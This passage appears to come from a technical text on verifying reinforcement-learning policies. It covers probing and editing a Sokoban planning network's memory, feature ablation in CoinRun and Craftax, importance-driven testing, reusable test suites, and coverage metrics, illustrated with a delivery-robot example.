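Some failures to decode a subsystem remain ambiguous. *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* reports no conclusive evidence of maps in the memories of sighted agents, even though sight makes navigation much more efficient. These agents may not need a map, or they may store one in a form the decoder couldn't read.

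Probes also require someone to name the quantity in advance. *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap* (2023) searched AlphaZero for concepts without starting from a human list. The researchers kept a concept only if they could teach it to another AI agent, and they compared AlphaZero's games with human games to check that it was new. They then used chess puzzles to test whether four leading grandmasters could learn the concepts. The search was still limited to concepts that correspond to a sparse linear direction in the activations.

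A failed probe is stronger evidence that a network does not track a quantity if the same method succeeds on a network known to track it. In the foraging study, the probes worked on agents with the extra position output and failed on agents without it. The second group also performed worse in large landscapes, which is consistent with their not having learned to track their position.

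## Editing a subsystem and watching what the agent does

Suppose a probe has found the positions of people in the delivery robot's memory. To test whether the robot uses them when it drives, an engineer can change a stored position while the robot is running. If changing a person's stored position from the left of the corridor to the right makes the robot steer to the other side, its steering depends on that information.

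Researchers have taken this approach furthest with a network that plays the puzzle game Sokoban, where the subsystem in question is a planner.

### A network that seemed to plan

In Sokoban, the player walks around a small warehouse and pushes boxes onto marked targets. The player can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the level impossible to finish. The standard levels have four boxes on an 8 by 8 grid. The player loses 0.1 points for each step, gains 1 point for pushing a box onto a target, loses 1 point for pushing a box off a target, and gains 10 points for finishing the level.

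Guez and colleagues designed the network, called DRC, in 2019. Its training is model-free, meaning the designers gave it neither a model of the game nor a procedure for searching through possible moves. Each of DRC's three layers keeps a memory made of 32 channels, and each channel is a map of the board with one number per square. Before every move, the network runs through all three layers three times, and each run is called a tick. A layer updates its numbers for a square mainly from the numbers for that square and its neighbours, so most information spreads across the board a little at a time.

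The first sign of planning was that the network solves more levels if the experimenter shows it the opening position for several steps and ignores the moves it chooses. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) measured a 4.7% gain from six of these "thinking steps", with a slight drop beyond 16. A planner would benefit from extra time, but so might a network that needs several steps to apply complicated rules of thumb.

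### Finding the plan in the network's memory

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the plan itself. They count an agent as planning if it forms sequences of possible future actions, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and lets them influence what it does.

The experimenters guessed that a planner in this network would work square by square, and defined two quantities for each square. The first is the direction from which the agent will next step onto the square. The second is the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Each quantity has five possible values: up, down, left, right, and never, which means the agent won't do it again. The true values depend on what the agent does later, so the experimenters could fill them in only after the episode ended.

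Each of their smallest probes received only the 32 numbers that one layer stored for one square. It had 160 weights, 32 for each of the five possible values. They trained the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 others. Baseline probes received the raw contents of the board instead.

Because the right answer for most squares is "never", Bush and colleagues used F1 scores instead of accuracy. For each value, F1 combines the share of the probe's predictions of that value that are correct with the share of true cases it finds. They averaged the five scores with equal weight. The probes on the network's memory far outperformed the baselines at all three layers. Adding the eight neighbouring squares to a probe's input hardly improved its score, though it helped the baselines considerably. The network therefore stores what it will do on a square at that square's place in memory.

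A baseline that takes only one or nine squares as input has little information about a route across the board. Scoring higher than this baseline shows that the network has brought information from elsewhere on the board to each square, but it doesn't show how.

The probes' predictions, drawn as arrows, usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, sometimes with an arrow missing. Over successive ticks, the routes grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and several grew at once. In some levels, a direct route appeared first, then was replaced by a longer one when it turned out to be blocked. In others, the routes for two boxes swapped targets.

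Bush and colleagues also held the agent still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks. Over those ticks, the F1 scores, which measure how well the arrows match the agent's later moves, rose. This shows the network settling on what it will do, but it isn't direct evidence that the plan improved.

### Sending the agent the long way round

To test whether the agent uses these arrows, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. Left alone, the agent takes the short route. They then edited its memory with the probes' own weights:

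g′ = g + w_k

Here g is the list of 32 numbers at a square, and w_k is the probe's list of weights for the value k, such as "left". The edit raises the probe's score for k by ‖w_k‖², whatever the score was before.

In 200 levels (25 designs, each in eight rotated or mirrored versions), the agent had a short route and a long route to the boxes. At every step, the experimenters added "never" to squares on the short route. They also added a direction at the first square of the long route until the agent stepped onto it. In 200 other levels, they made the equivalent edits for a box with two routes to its target. An edit succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the edits with random vectors of about the same size.

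| Layer edited | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors succeeded surprisingly often, and their success rate varied greatly between sets, with standard deviations of up to 38 percentage points. Disturbing the squares on the short route may sometimes make the agent avoid them, whatever the vector represents. The box edits at the third layer are the most convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

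The edits marked only the start of the long route, so the agent still had to find the rest. In the examples that Bush and colleagues show, the arrows decoded from the agent's memory changed after the edit to follow the long route. This change is expected if the agent replanned, and hard to explain if each edit only forced the next move.

They also examined copies of the network saved at intervals during the first 50 million steps of training. The better a probe could read the arrows in a copy, the more additional levels that copy solved when it was given time to compute before acting. This correlation is weaker evidence than the edits, since training might improve both for separate reasons.

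### Edits on ordinary hard levels

The two-route levels were simple and purpose-built. Taufeeque and colleagues edited the memory of a similar network on the standard collection's hard levels, which are the ones earlier DRC networks could not solve.

They used a more careful edit. If h is the network's memory at a square and p is the probe's list of weights for the desired direction, the edited memory is

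h′ = h + p × max(0, α − h·p) / ‖p‖²

The edit is the smallest change that raises the probe's score to at least α, so nothing changes if the score is already that high. The experimenters also set the scores for the other directions to zero. The table's average column gives the share of edits after which the agent acted in line with the edit.

| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
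| Direction in which a box will leave each square | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction in which the agent will leave each square | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe for the next box scored slightly higher than the probe for the agent's direction, but editing the network's memory along the direction found by either probe had little effect. An engineer who judged by probe scores alone would have overestimated how much these parts of the memory matter.

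The agent often didn't follow an edit that would have pushed a box into an obvious dead end, such as against a wall that the box would later have to leave. To allow for this, the experimenters tried all three alternative directions for a box and counted a success in the best-case column if any of them worked. This is reasonable for an agent that checks its moves, but it also gives each edit three chances to succeed.

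Edits to the agent's own direction succeeded more than 90% of the time in Bush and colleagues' purpose-built levels and 7.1% of the time in Taufeeque and colleagues' tests. The tasks were very different. Bush and colleagues edited several squares and offered the agent a second route that also solved the level, while Taufeeque and colleagues edited a single square on levels where most alternatives are bad. When Taufeeque and colleagues stopped imposing a poor plan, the agent usually found a better one and followed it.

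### Walking in circles to gain time

The agent sometimes walks in a loop at the start of a level without touching a box, although it loses points for every step. Taufeeque and colleagues suspected that this "pacing" gives it more ticks to plan. They collected 13,702 loops on medium-difficulty levels, and most began in the first five steps.

The researchers tested the idea without editing the network's memory, by giving the agent the time it seemed to lack. Six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early loops. In another test, they waited until the agent was about to walk a loop and made it stand still for as many steps as the loop would have taken. In at least 60% of levels, the agent then followed the path it had originally taken after the loop for at least 30 steps, the median solution length on the easier training levels.

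The probe results fit this explanation. On hard levels, the F1 score of the box arrows averaged 51% at the start of a loop, compared with 68% at matching moments outside loops. It then rose by 0.96 points per step during loops and 0.60 elsewhere. New versions of the network, trained with an option to stand still for a smaller penalty than moving, replaced many of their looping steps with standing still. Some loops are probably accidental, since the measurements for loops overlap with those from outside loops.

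The extra thinking time helps mainly by preventing early mistakes. The agent solved some levels only when given six thinking steps. Without them, it put the first box on a target about four steps too soon in those levels, which sometimes blocked the rest of the solution.

### How the network builds its plan

A probe combines many activations, some of which may only correlate with the plan. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) instead inspected all 96 channels in the network's three layers directly. They found 59 "path channels", of which 20 mark where boxes will move in a particular direction, 10 do the same for the agent, and 29 combine directions. Another eight channels mark objects, mostly targets, and eight hold the next action. They could not interpret the remaining 21.

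To test this division, they erased what a channel had carried over from earlier steps and recomputed its value from the previous observation alone. The channel could still respond to the board but couldn't store a plan. Doing this to the 59 path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while doing it to the other 37 channels cut it by 10.5%. Doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels still cut the share by 41.3%, so the number of channels disturbed doesn't fully explain the difference.

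Editing the box-movement channels made the agent take a different action in 86.3% of cases, about the same as the 82.5% for the earlier probe. For the channels that track the agent's own movement, the rate was 53.2%, up from 20.7% with the probe. The 53.2% figure is probably too low, because these channels matter only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moments when it was. Edits to the channels that hold the next action worked almost every time, but these channels sit just before the network's output, so this result is only weak evidence about planning.

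The network's kernels, which are the small grids of weights that connect one channel to another across neighbouring squares, show how the plan forms:

1. One set of kernels responds to boxes and targets by placing the first arrows next to them.
2. "Plan extension kernels" lengthen each route by a square at a time, forwards from boxes and backwards from targets. The kernels for going straight are stronger than those for turning, so a route turns mainly when it can't continue.
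3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which stop the route. The same kernels carry these values back along it and erase it, which lets another route grow.
4. Where two routes leave the same square in different directions, each suppresses the other until only the stronger remains.

Taufeeque and colleagues tested the last two steps by intervention. In one level, a route ran into a wall, and they made the negative values there positive. The network then planned straight through the wall instead of backing out. They repeated this across 512 levels at moments when part of a plan was fading next to a negative value. The edit stopped the fading 85.1% of the time in channels that hold moves far in the future, and 48.9% of the time in channels that hold imminent moves, where negative values also have other functions. They also set the kernels between "down" and "right" to zero in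 a level with two equally good routes, and both routes then stayed active.

The agent normally takes the shorter of two routes, as the penalty for each step would encourage. In a further experiment, Taufeeque and colleagues placed two unfinished routes in its memory, one of 13 squares and one of 7, each lacking its last two squares. The agent chose the longer route. When the longer route lacked three squares and the shorter one still lacked two, the agent chose the shorter. The network apparently selects whichever route connects first and most strongly. Short routes normally connect first because every route grows at the same speed, so tests of ordinary behaviour would not have distinguished this rule from a preference for short routes.

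The kernels also settled a question left open in 2024, when Taufeeque and colleagues looked for a stored value for each plan, found none, and tentatively concluded that the network doesn't compare complete plans and pick the most valuable. The later work shows that routes do compete, but through the strength of their activations at each square, which is closer to a series of local contests than to the search in a conventional chess program.

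### What the account leaves out

The 21 unlabeled channels are apparently not very useful, but the labels on the others are incomplete. Taufeeque and colleagues tried to predict each channel's activations from the objects on the board and the future moves of the boxes and agent. The predictions had a 66.4% correlation with the true values for the box-movement channels and 48.0% for the combined channels. They regard these figures as lower bounds because their simple formula can't represent a route that the network considered and dropped.

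Some of the agent's behaviour is also unexplained. It sometimes pushes one box part of the way, turns to a second, and then returns to the first, which saves walking, but the account doesn't explain when it switches. Moving the agent by one square or slightly changing an obstacle can also change which plan it chooses, even when there is no good reason for the change.

The planner fails on long routes because the activations in its path channels fade as a route gets longer. The network trained on boards of 10 by 10 squares, including the outer walls, but its layers can process boards of any size once a small probe replaces the part that picks the action. On simple zigzag levels, it succeeded on boards of up to 15 by 15 squares and failed on anything larger, however long it ran.

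Multiplying the weights that maintain the memory by 1.2 kept the routes from fading so soon. The network could then solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25 and another level enlarged to 40 by 40. With a factor of 1.4, it could get stuck on a wrong route. These edits support the explanation, because a wrong diagnosis would be unlikely to lead to a working repair. They also show that a policy can contain a real planner that works on boards somewhat larger than the ones it trained on but fails once the routes become long enough.

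Taufeeque and colleagues found the same kinds of channels and kernels in four other DRC networks trained from different random starting weights. Bush and colleagues also report signs of planning in another type of network that plays Sokoban, and in DRC agents that play a small version of Pac-Man. It is still unclear whether an ordinary network would learn to plan in an ordinary task. DRC's memory is laid out like the board, which probably makes a square-by-square plan easier to learn and to find.

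### Removing a feature from a CoinRun agent

The Sokoban edits mostly replace one plan with another. An engineer can also remove a piece of information and count the resulting failures. Researchers did this in 2020 with an agent that plays CoinRun, a platform game with a coin at the end of each level. The agent has no memory and chooses each action from a single image.

They first estimated how much each part of one hidden layer contributed to the network's prediction that it would finish the level. This gave them directions in the layer's activations that responded to particular objects, such as buzzsaws or enemies moving left. To remove the direction v, they changed the weights of the next layer so that it received each activation vector multiplied by

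P = I − vvᵀ/‖v‖²

The matrix P removes only the part of the activations that lies along v. Each version of the agent then played 10,000 levels, and what it had hit was recorded each time it failed.

| Version of the agent | Buzzsaw | Enemy moving left | Enemy moving right | Several or other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw direction removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
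| Left-moving enemy direction removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |

Each edit greatly increased one kind of failure and left most others unchanged. A general loss of skill would have increased every kind, so the agent must have been using the edited directions to avoid these particular hazards. Collisions with enemies moving right rose, perhaps because enemies can turn round.

The edit only partly blinded the agent to buzzsaws. The original agent hit a buzzsaw in 32.20% of levels when the buzzsaws were made invisible on the screen, so removing the direction had produced only about 39% of the increase in collisions that real blindness would cause. Repeating the edit could not raise this much beyond 50% without harming the agent's other abilities. The network evidently has at least one other way to detect buzzsaws.

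The researchers used invisible buzzsaws to measure how much these backup pathways contributed. Suppose an engineer removes the direction for people from the delivery robot's network and the robot still stops for most of them. Hiding people from the camera would show how often the robot fails to stop when it can't detect them at all. The difference between that failure rate and the rate after the edit would show how much of the robot's person detection the engineer has yet to find.

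### An agent that probe directions could not redirect

A preliminary experiment with Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, had a less encouraging result. It aimed to find where an agent represents its current goal and replace that goal with another. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million weights, trained for 1 billion steps to gather resources, make tools and fight monsters.

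Linear probes predicted the agent's likely goals accurately, but so did baseline probes on the raw observation, because what the agent can see and what it is carrying usually make its next goal obvious. Adding the probes' vectors to the agent's activations did not make it pursue the chosen goals. In Sokoban, by contrast, the probes had far outscored their baselines before any editing. A probe that doesn't beat its baseline is a poor guide to where to edit.

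The second attempt edited weights instead of activations. The experimenters retrained copies of the agent on new rewards, such as one for killing cows, and transplanted the changed weights into the original agent. Moving between 500 and 50,000 of the 5 million weights was enough for the original to match the retrained copy on the new task. Different tasks involved different sets of weights, and the behaviour looked more like a strengthened reflex than a general planner with a new goal. It is hard to say how much of this behaviour the original agent already had, because retraining could have created what the transplant carried over.

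The negative result shows that edits based on probes can fail outright, which makes their success in Sokoban more informative. It doesn't prove that the agent has no goals in its activations, since the experimenters may have probed for the wrong ones.

### Edits that the network would never make itself

An edit can put a network into a state that never arises when it runs normally. If the agent then acts strangely, the engineer learns little about what the edited information does. In the hard Sokoban levels, small values of α, the strength of the edit, had no effect, and large values made the agent move at random. The experimenters had to search for a value in between, and a different value would have given a different success rate.

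An edit can also conflict with the rest of the agent's memory. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the memory for the square under the box, and they suspect that the agent abandoned imposed plans and ignored some edits because the surrounding squares still held the old route. An edit that fails for this reason doesn't show that the agent ignores the plan.

One safeguard is to test random vectors of the same size, which shows how much any disturbance of that strength would change behaviour. Another is to recompute a channel from a recent observation, as in the test of the path channels, which keeps the activations closer to those that occurred in training. For the delivery robot, an engineer could record the relevant activations with a person on the right of the corridor and copy them into a run with the person on the left. The copied activations and the rest of the network's state would each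 be realistic, but they would conflict if the robot also stored the person's position somewhere else.

### Whether the method assumes what it sets out to prove

Richens and colleagues object to using interventions to establish that an agent has a world model. In these tests, experimenters edit a network's representation of the world and check that the agent changes its behaviour as if the world itself had changed. An agent passes only if it responds appropriately to altered circumstances, and by a theorem of Richens and Everitt, an agent that does well under enough alterations must already have a causal world model. Richens and colleagues therefore argue that requiring a consistent response is close to assuming the conclusion.

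In these studies, the experimenters measured whether the agent responded consistently. If they had assumed it, the objection would be decisive. The agent did not respond consistently in Craftax, or to most edits to its own direction in the hard Sokoban levels. If responding consistently is nearly the same as having a causal model, then observing consistent responses is good evidence of one.

The objection is stronger when an edit fails. The agent might have an accurate model but plan badly with it, or the edit might have disrupted the planner. Either would produce an inconsistent response that wrongly suggests the agent has no model. The objection also limits what a few successes can show, because the theorem requires good behaviour under a large set of changes, and several hundred edited levels of one kind fall well short of that. Experimenters also make consistent responses more likely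 to appear when they choose an edit's strength by its success rate.

Most of the Sokoban edits change the agent's plan rather than its beliefs about the world. They test whether the agent acts on its plan, and the objection hardly applies to that claim. Reversing the negative values at a wall comes closer to changing a belief about the world, and the resulting plan went through the wall.

Richens and colleagues also point out that when a trained probe finds a world model, it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, in the probe, or partly in each. The path channels largely avoid this problem because a single channel can be read without a probe. The kernels provide evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's responses. Anyone can read their weights and see that they shift an arrow by one square in the direction of the push, which is part of the rule for how boxes move. Taufeeque and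 colleagues therefore claim only that the network has learned some components of a transition model.

Richens and colleagues' preferred alternative can't be used here because the Sokoban agent doesn't accept goals. Sokoban also violates their assumption that the agent can get from any state to any other, because a box in a corner can't be moved.

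## Choosing critical states and measuring how well tests cover them

Probes and edits require access to the inside of the network. A designer can instead test the policy without that access by checking what it does in the states where its choice of action matters most. For the delivery robot, this means working out when a wrong action could injure someone or strand the robot, setting up those situations, and recording what it does. The robot passes if it brakes for people in all of them, even if no one can find a people detector inside its network. It is hard to choose the right states and to know how much the choice leaves out.

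### Which states are critical

A state is critical if the choice of action there strongly affects safety or success. A critical region is a set of such states.

The simplest way to find critical states is to write a hazard list. The engineer goes through accident reports, the floor plan and the robot's specifications, and writes down situations such as a person stepping out of a doorway or a low battery far from the charger. Anyone can read the list and object to it, and it can include events that have never happened. But it contains only what its writers thought of. Probably no one would have listed ring-shaped groups as a hazard for KataGo before an adversary exploited them.

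A more systematic approach is to calculate how much the choice of action matters. Let Q(s, a) be the probability that the robot finishes its trip without a collision if it takes action a in state s and then acts as well as possible. The value gap is

gap(s) = max_a Q(s, a) − min_a Q(s, a)

If the robot is two metres from a person, braking might give a 0.99 chance of a safe trip and continuing to drive might give 0.40, so the gap is 0.59. In an empty corridor, the best and worst actions might give 0.999 and 0.998, a gap of 0.001. If the robot is half a metre from a person at full speed, the chance might be 0.05 whatever it does, so the gap is zero. A state where a crash is almost certain is therefore not critical in this sense, and the critical decision came earlier, when the robot could still have slowed down.

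Calculating Q exactly requires a model of the environment. Many agents learn their own estimates of how good each action is, but these are risky to use for choosing critical states. An agent that never learned that people step out of doorways would probably rate braking and continuing to drive about equally, and a ranking based on its estimates would leave out the situation that most needs testing.

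Engineers can also alter a policy's actions and see which changes make it fail. Pouget and colleagues did this in 2021 by adapting statistical fault localisation, a debugging technique that compares failing runs of a program with successful ones. They ranked a policy's decisions using runs of the original policy and of slightly altered copies, according to *Test Where Decisions Matter* (Pranger, Chockler and colleagues, 2024). For the delivery robot, an engineer might replace the chosen action with "keep driving" in randomly chosen states on each run. If 40% of runs fail when those states include the approach to the lift, and 5% fail otherwise, the decision at the lift ranks high.

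This requires no model, but the altered runs mostly stay near the policy's usual routes, so they contain little information about a storeroom the robot seldom enters. The ranking can also miss decisions the policy already gets wrong. If the robot never brakes for people, replacing its action with "keep driving" changes nothing, so the encounter appears unimportant. Such rankings were designed to explain and simplify policies, and they are better suited to that than to finding missing subsystems.

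### Testing the most important decisions first

Pranger and colleagues based a complete testing procedure on the value gap. The tester needs a Markov decision process with a finite number of states, a safety requirement such as "never collide", and a threshold δ, the lowest acceptable probability of meeting the requirement. The policy must be deterministic and choose its action from the current state alone.

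For each state s, software calculates two numbers from the model without running the policy:

e_opt(s) = the highest probability of staying safe that any policy can achieve from s

e_pes(s) = the lowest probability of staying safe under any policy from s

The policy's true probability of staying safe must lie between the optimistic estimate e_opt and the pessimistic estimate e_pes. The importance of a state is the value gap, calculated from the optimistic estimates:

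rank(s) = max over a, a′ of [ e_opt(s, a) − e_opt(s, a′) ]

where e_opt(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) e_opt(s′), summed over the possible next states s′.

The procedure then runs as follows:

1. Calculate both estimates for every state.
2. Mark a state as safe if e_pes is at least δ, and as failing if e_opt is below δ.
3. Stop if the two estimates are nearly equal in every state.
4. Otherwise, rank the states and query the policy in the highest-ranked ones to see which action it takes.
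5. Delete the actions it didn't take in those states from the model, and return to step 1.

Suppose the delivery robot drives along a corridor to a doorway, where a person steps out with probability 0.1. The robot can pass the doorway slowly or fast. If someone steps out, it can brake or drive on. Braking always works at low speed and works 40% of the time at high speed, while driving on always causes a collision. Before any queries, the estimates are:

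| State | Optimistic | Pessimistic | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anywhere in the corridor before the doorway | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| At the doorway | 1 | 0.9 | 0.06 |
| Person ahead, robot slow | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Person ahead, robot fast | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 |

With δ = 0.95, the last state fails at once because even the best policy is safe only 40% of the time. The tester queries the two states with a person ahead and finds that the robot brakes in both. This raises the pessimistic estimate for the doorway to 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.94, which is still too low to call it safe, so the tester queries the doorway too. If the robot passes it fast, both estimates become 0.94, and the doorway fails, along with every position in the corridor leading to it. The tester has then settled the whole corridor with three queries, however many positions the model divides it into, and has found that the mistake is the robot's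 speed at the doorway, not its braking.

If the robot had failed to brake at low speed, the best possible result at the doorway would have been 0.94, and the doorway would have failed without a query. A failure therefore spreads backwards to the states that lead to it.

The procedure can certify states the tester never queried because the pessimistic estimate, e_pes, uses the worst action wherever the policy's choice is unknown. Each deletion can only raise this estimate or lower the optimistic one. Once the tester has queried every state, only one policy remains in the model and the two estimates are equal, so the procedure always ends.

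### Results on a grid, a drone and a ski slope

Pranger and colleagues first tried this on a 7 by 7 grid in which the agent could face four ways, giving 196 states. The agent's task was to reach a goal, and the requirement was that it avoid lava with certainty. The tiles around the lava were slippery, so when the agent tried to move forward on one of them, it reached the intended square only a third of the time.

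The experimenters tested two agents with the same type of network and amount of training. One began every training episode from the same state, and the other began from random states. For the fixed-start agent, 33 queries were enough to classify all 196 states, 145 as safe and 51 as failing. When the experimenters queried states in random order, they had to query almost all of them to get the same result. Running the agent from random starting points revealed only a few of the failures.

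The 51 failures can't all count against the agent, because they include states where no policy could be certain of avoiding the lava. Pranger and colleagues give no separate count of these. A single round of queries verified that the random-start agent was safe in every state where safety was possible. Any failures by the fixed-start agent in those states were therefore avoidable, and probably reflect parts of the grid where it had little practice.

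A second experiment separated avoidable from unavoidable failures. It used drone navigation policies that another team had designed to be safe, in a model with 25,517 states and random wind. The drone had to avoid buildings and stay within the boundaries with a probability of at least 95%. At the three lowest of five wind settings, the policies were safe in every state where any policy could be safe. At the two highest settings, they failed in 15 and 775 states where a safe alternative existed.

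At the first of these settings, random testing with 50,000 queries found an average of 613 failed tests. There were only 15 avoidable failure states among more than 25,000, so most of the failed tests must have started from positions where failure was unavoidable or involved bad luck with the wind. An engineer who counted all 613 failures as policy mistakes would have greatly overestimated how many the policy made.

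Ranking the states also saved time compared with querying them in random order. The total fell from about 30 minutes to less than 5 in the lightest wind, and from 67 minutes to 40 in the strongest.

The procedure also works for success instead of safety if the estimates measure expected reward. In a model of part of Barcelona with 426 states, an agent had to reach the Sagrada Família within 100 steps without driving the wrong way down one-way streets. The important states were the crossings, since the agent has little to decide elsewhere. One agent did well across much of the map but made wrong turns at several crossings. Ranking the states saved almost no time for a second agent, which acted optimally everywhere.

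The largest experiment used Atari Skiing, with about 2.2 million states describing the skier's position, tilt and speed. Pranger and colleagues grouped similar high-ranking states into clusters and tested a random 20% of each cluster. They marked a whole cluster as failing if any tested state failed, and as safe otherwise. With an average of 25 states per cluster, this needed up to five times fewer tests. Total running time fell by less, from 127 minutes to 86, because calculating the estimates also takes time. The agent avoided trees and poles unless it started too close to one.

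The guarantee no longer holds with clustering, because the tester tries only some of the states in each cluster. If one state in a cluster of 25 is unsafe and the tester tries five at random, there is an 80% chance of missing it. If three are unsafe, the chance of missing all of them is still about 50%. Clustering also produces false alarms, since one failure marks every state in the cluster as unsafe. Larger clusters made the unsafe regions look bigger than they were and required more tests around them in later rounds, so testing finished fastest with the smallest clusters.

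### What the guarantee requires

The guarantee applies to the model, so it depends on the model's states and probabilities being accurate. If the model of the corridor leaves out people stepping through the doorway, the doorway has a rank of zero and counts as safe without a query. The same can happen if the model underestimates the danger. With a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.1, the pessimistic estimate at the doorway is 0.99, which is above the threshold even for a robot that never brakes. In the real corridor, that robot would hit someone on one trip in ten. Designers can use importance-driven testing to find which modelled decisions matter, but someone still has to identify the hazard and include it in the model.

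The model must also be small enough to analyze in a reasonable time. The Skiing test without clustering took about two hours for 2.2 million states on a desktop computer. Even if the time grew only linearly with the number of states, a model with a trillion states would take more than a century.

The delivery robot's policy also has a memory, so it may act differently on two visits to the same place, and one query there is not enough to predict what it will do. The policy takes camera images as input, so the tester would also need a realistic image for every queried state. Pranger and colleagues plan to extend the method to policies that choose actions at random, and to use discrete models learned from continuous environments. A learned model would be easier to obtain but could omit the same rare events that were missing from the policy's training.

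### Finding hard tests by comparing policies

Without a model, an engineer can still look for states where decisions matter by starting several policies from the same state. If some succeed and others fail, the outcome depends on how the policy acts. *Reusable Test Suites for Reinforcement Learning* (Betten, Mazouni and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea to build tests that work for more than one policy. Most existing tools search for failures of one policy, which takes a lot of computation to repeat for every new version and often produces tests that no policy could pass.

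They scored each candidate test x by running m policies on it:

difficulty(x) = (number of policies that fail x) / m if at least one passes, and 0 otherwise

With 15 policies, the highest possible score is 14/15, for a test that only one policy passes. A passing policy proves that the test is possible, so no expert needs to check.

To keep the tests varied, Betten and colleagues sorted them into a grid by how much the policies' observations differed after the start of the test and by how confident the policies were in their choice of action. They kept only the hardest test in each cell.

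The experiments used small versions of four Atari games, with more than 100 policies trained for each. Each test fixed the starting state and all later random events, and a policy failed if its game ended within ten steps. Fifteen policies were used to select the tests, and 20 others of similar strength were evaluated on them.

Selecting tests with 15 policies instead of one raised the average failure rate. When the candidate tests came from an existing search tool, the increase was about 5 percentage points in Asterix, 17 in Breakout, 10 in Seaquest and 6 in Space Invaders. When the search was designed to find tests that many policies fail, the increase was about 23 points in Asterix, 15 in Breakout and 14 in Seaquest (from 77% to 92%), and about the same as before in Space Invaders. Using more policies made the selected tests harder, but each additional policy helped less.

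In Space Invaders, only 38% of the failures that the search tool found for a single policy were shown to be avoidable. Betten and colleagues suspect that many of the others were unavoidable, the same problem that inflated the failure count in the drone experiment.

The grid usually increased variety as well. Compared with keeping only the 2,500 hardest tests, it raised the number of different observations per test from about 2 to 31 in Space Invaders and from 11 to 15 in Asterix. In Breakout, the simplest game, the number fell from 14 to 12.

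The difficulty score misses weaknesses that all the selecting policies share. If every policy fails a test, the test scores zero, even if a person could pass it easily. Go programs trained by self-play might discard tests involving ring-shaped groups for this reason. The policies in these experiments all learned with the same algorithm, so they may well have shared weaknesses. Adding a hand-written controller or a human player to the selecting group would help, because a single pass is enough to keep a test.

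### Counting the situations that tests have reached

A suite of hard tests can still miss whole areas of the building. To measure this, the engineer needs a stated set of situations and a way to count how many of them the tests have reached. The most direct way is to divide each variable into ranges, called bins. Every combination of bins is a cell, and

coverage = (cells containing at least one test) / (all cells)

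The number of cells grows exponentially with the number of variables. In the standard problem of balancing a pole on a cart, the state consists of the cart's position and speed and the pole's angle and rate of turn. With four bins for each of these four variables, there are 4⁴ = 256 cells, which is easy to cover. Five vehicles on a road, each with a position and a speed in two directions, require 20 variables, which give 4²⁰, or about 10¹² cells. Covering them all at one test per second would take about 35,000 years. Even then, four bins are too coarse for most purposes, since each bin would span 10 metres of a 40-metre corridor.

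*Assessing and Accelerating Coverage in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kusari, 2020) avoids this growth by compressing the states to two dimensions with t-SNE, a method that places similar high-dimensional points near each other on a flat map. It then lays a fine grid over the map and calculates the share of cells that contain at least one visited state. The paper calls the result a pseudo-coverage because a higher value is better but doesn't correspond to a known share of the real state space.

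The map is built from states visited in training, so a region that no episode has entered may not appear as a gap. An empty cell is also hard to translate into a situation to test. Kusari made a new map for each batch of episodes and added its occupied cells to the earlier count, but t-SNE arranges each batch afresh, so the same cell may represent different states in different batches.

Kusari also tried to increase coverage by choosing where episodes start. Some episodes began in little-explored areas, and others began close to the starting state with the highest score so far. Over 50 runs of the pole-balancing task, this raised pseudo-coverage by 19.5% and reward per episode by 42.3% after 1,000 episodes. The increase in reward is weak evidence that better coverage produced a better policy. Under Kusari's settings, about 86% of episodes were starting near a high-scoring state by the end,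 and those starts may have been easier.

Other researchers count parts of the network instead of situations. Neuron coverage is the share of a network's units whose activation exceeds a chosen threshold in at least one test. It resembles the common software-testing practice of recording which lines of a program the tests have run.

Neuron coverage can miss a missing subsystem even when it reaches 100%. If the delivery robot never learned to detect people, its network may have no units that respond to them, and tests in empty corridors could then activate every unit. With ordinary code, an engineer can at least see that an untested function exists, but a function that training never created has no units to show up as untested.

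Neuron coverage can also change when the policy's behavior doesn't. In many networks, doubling a unit's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights doubles its activation but leaves every action the same. An engineer could therefore raise neuron coverage by pushing units over a fixed threshold, without running a new test. Pranger and colleagues mention that some researchers rank neurons by importance before measuring coverage. That approach can't reveal a subsystem that the network lacks.

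There is still a weaker case for examining the network's internal states. Stefani, Christensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* that similar inputs can lead to very different internal states, and different inputs to nearly identical ones. Tests spaced evenly across the inputs therefore may not be spaced evenly across what the network distinguishes. They regard input coverage and internal-state coverage as complementary.

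### What European aviation guidance asks for

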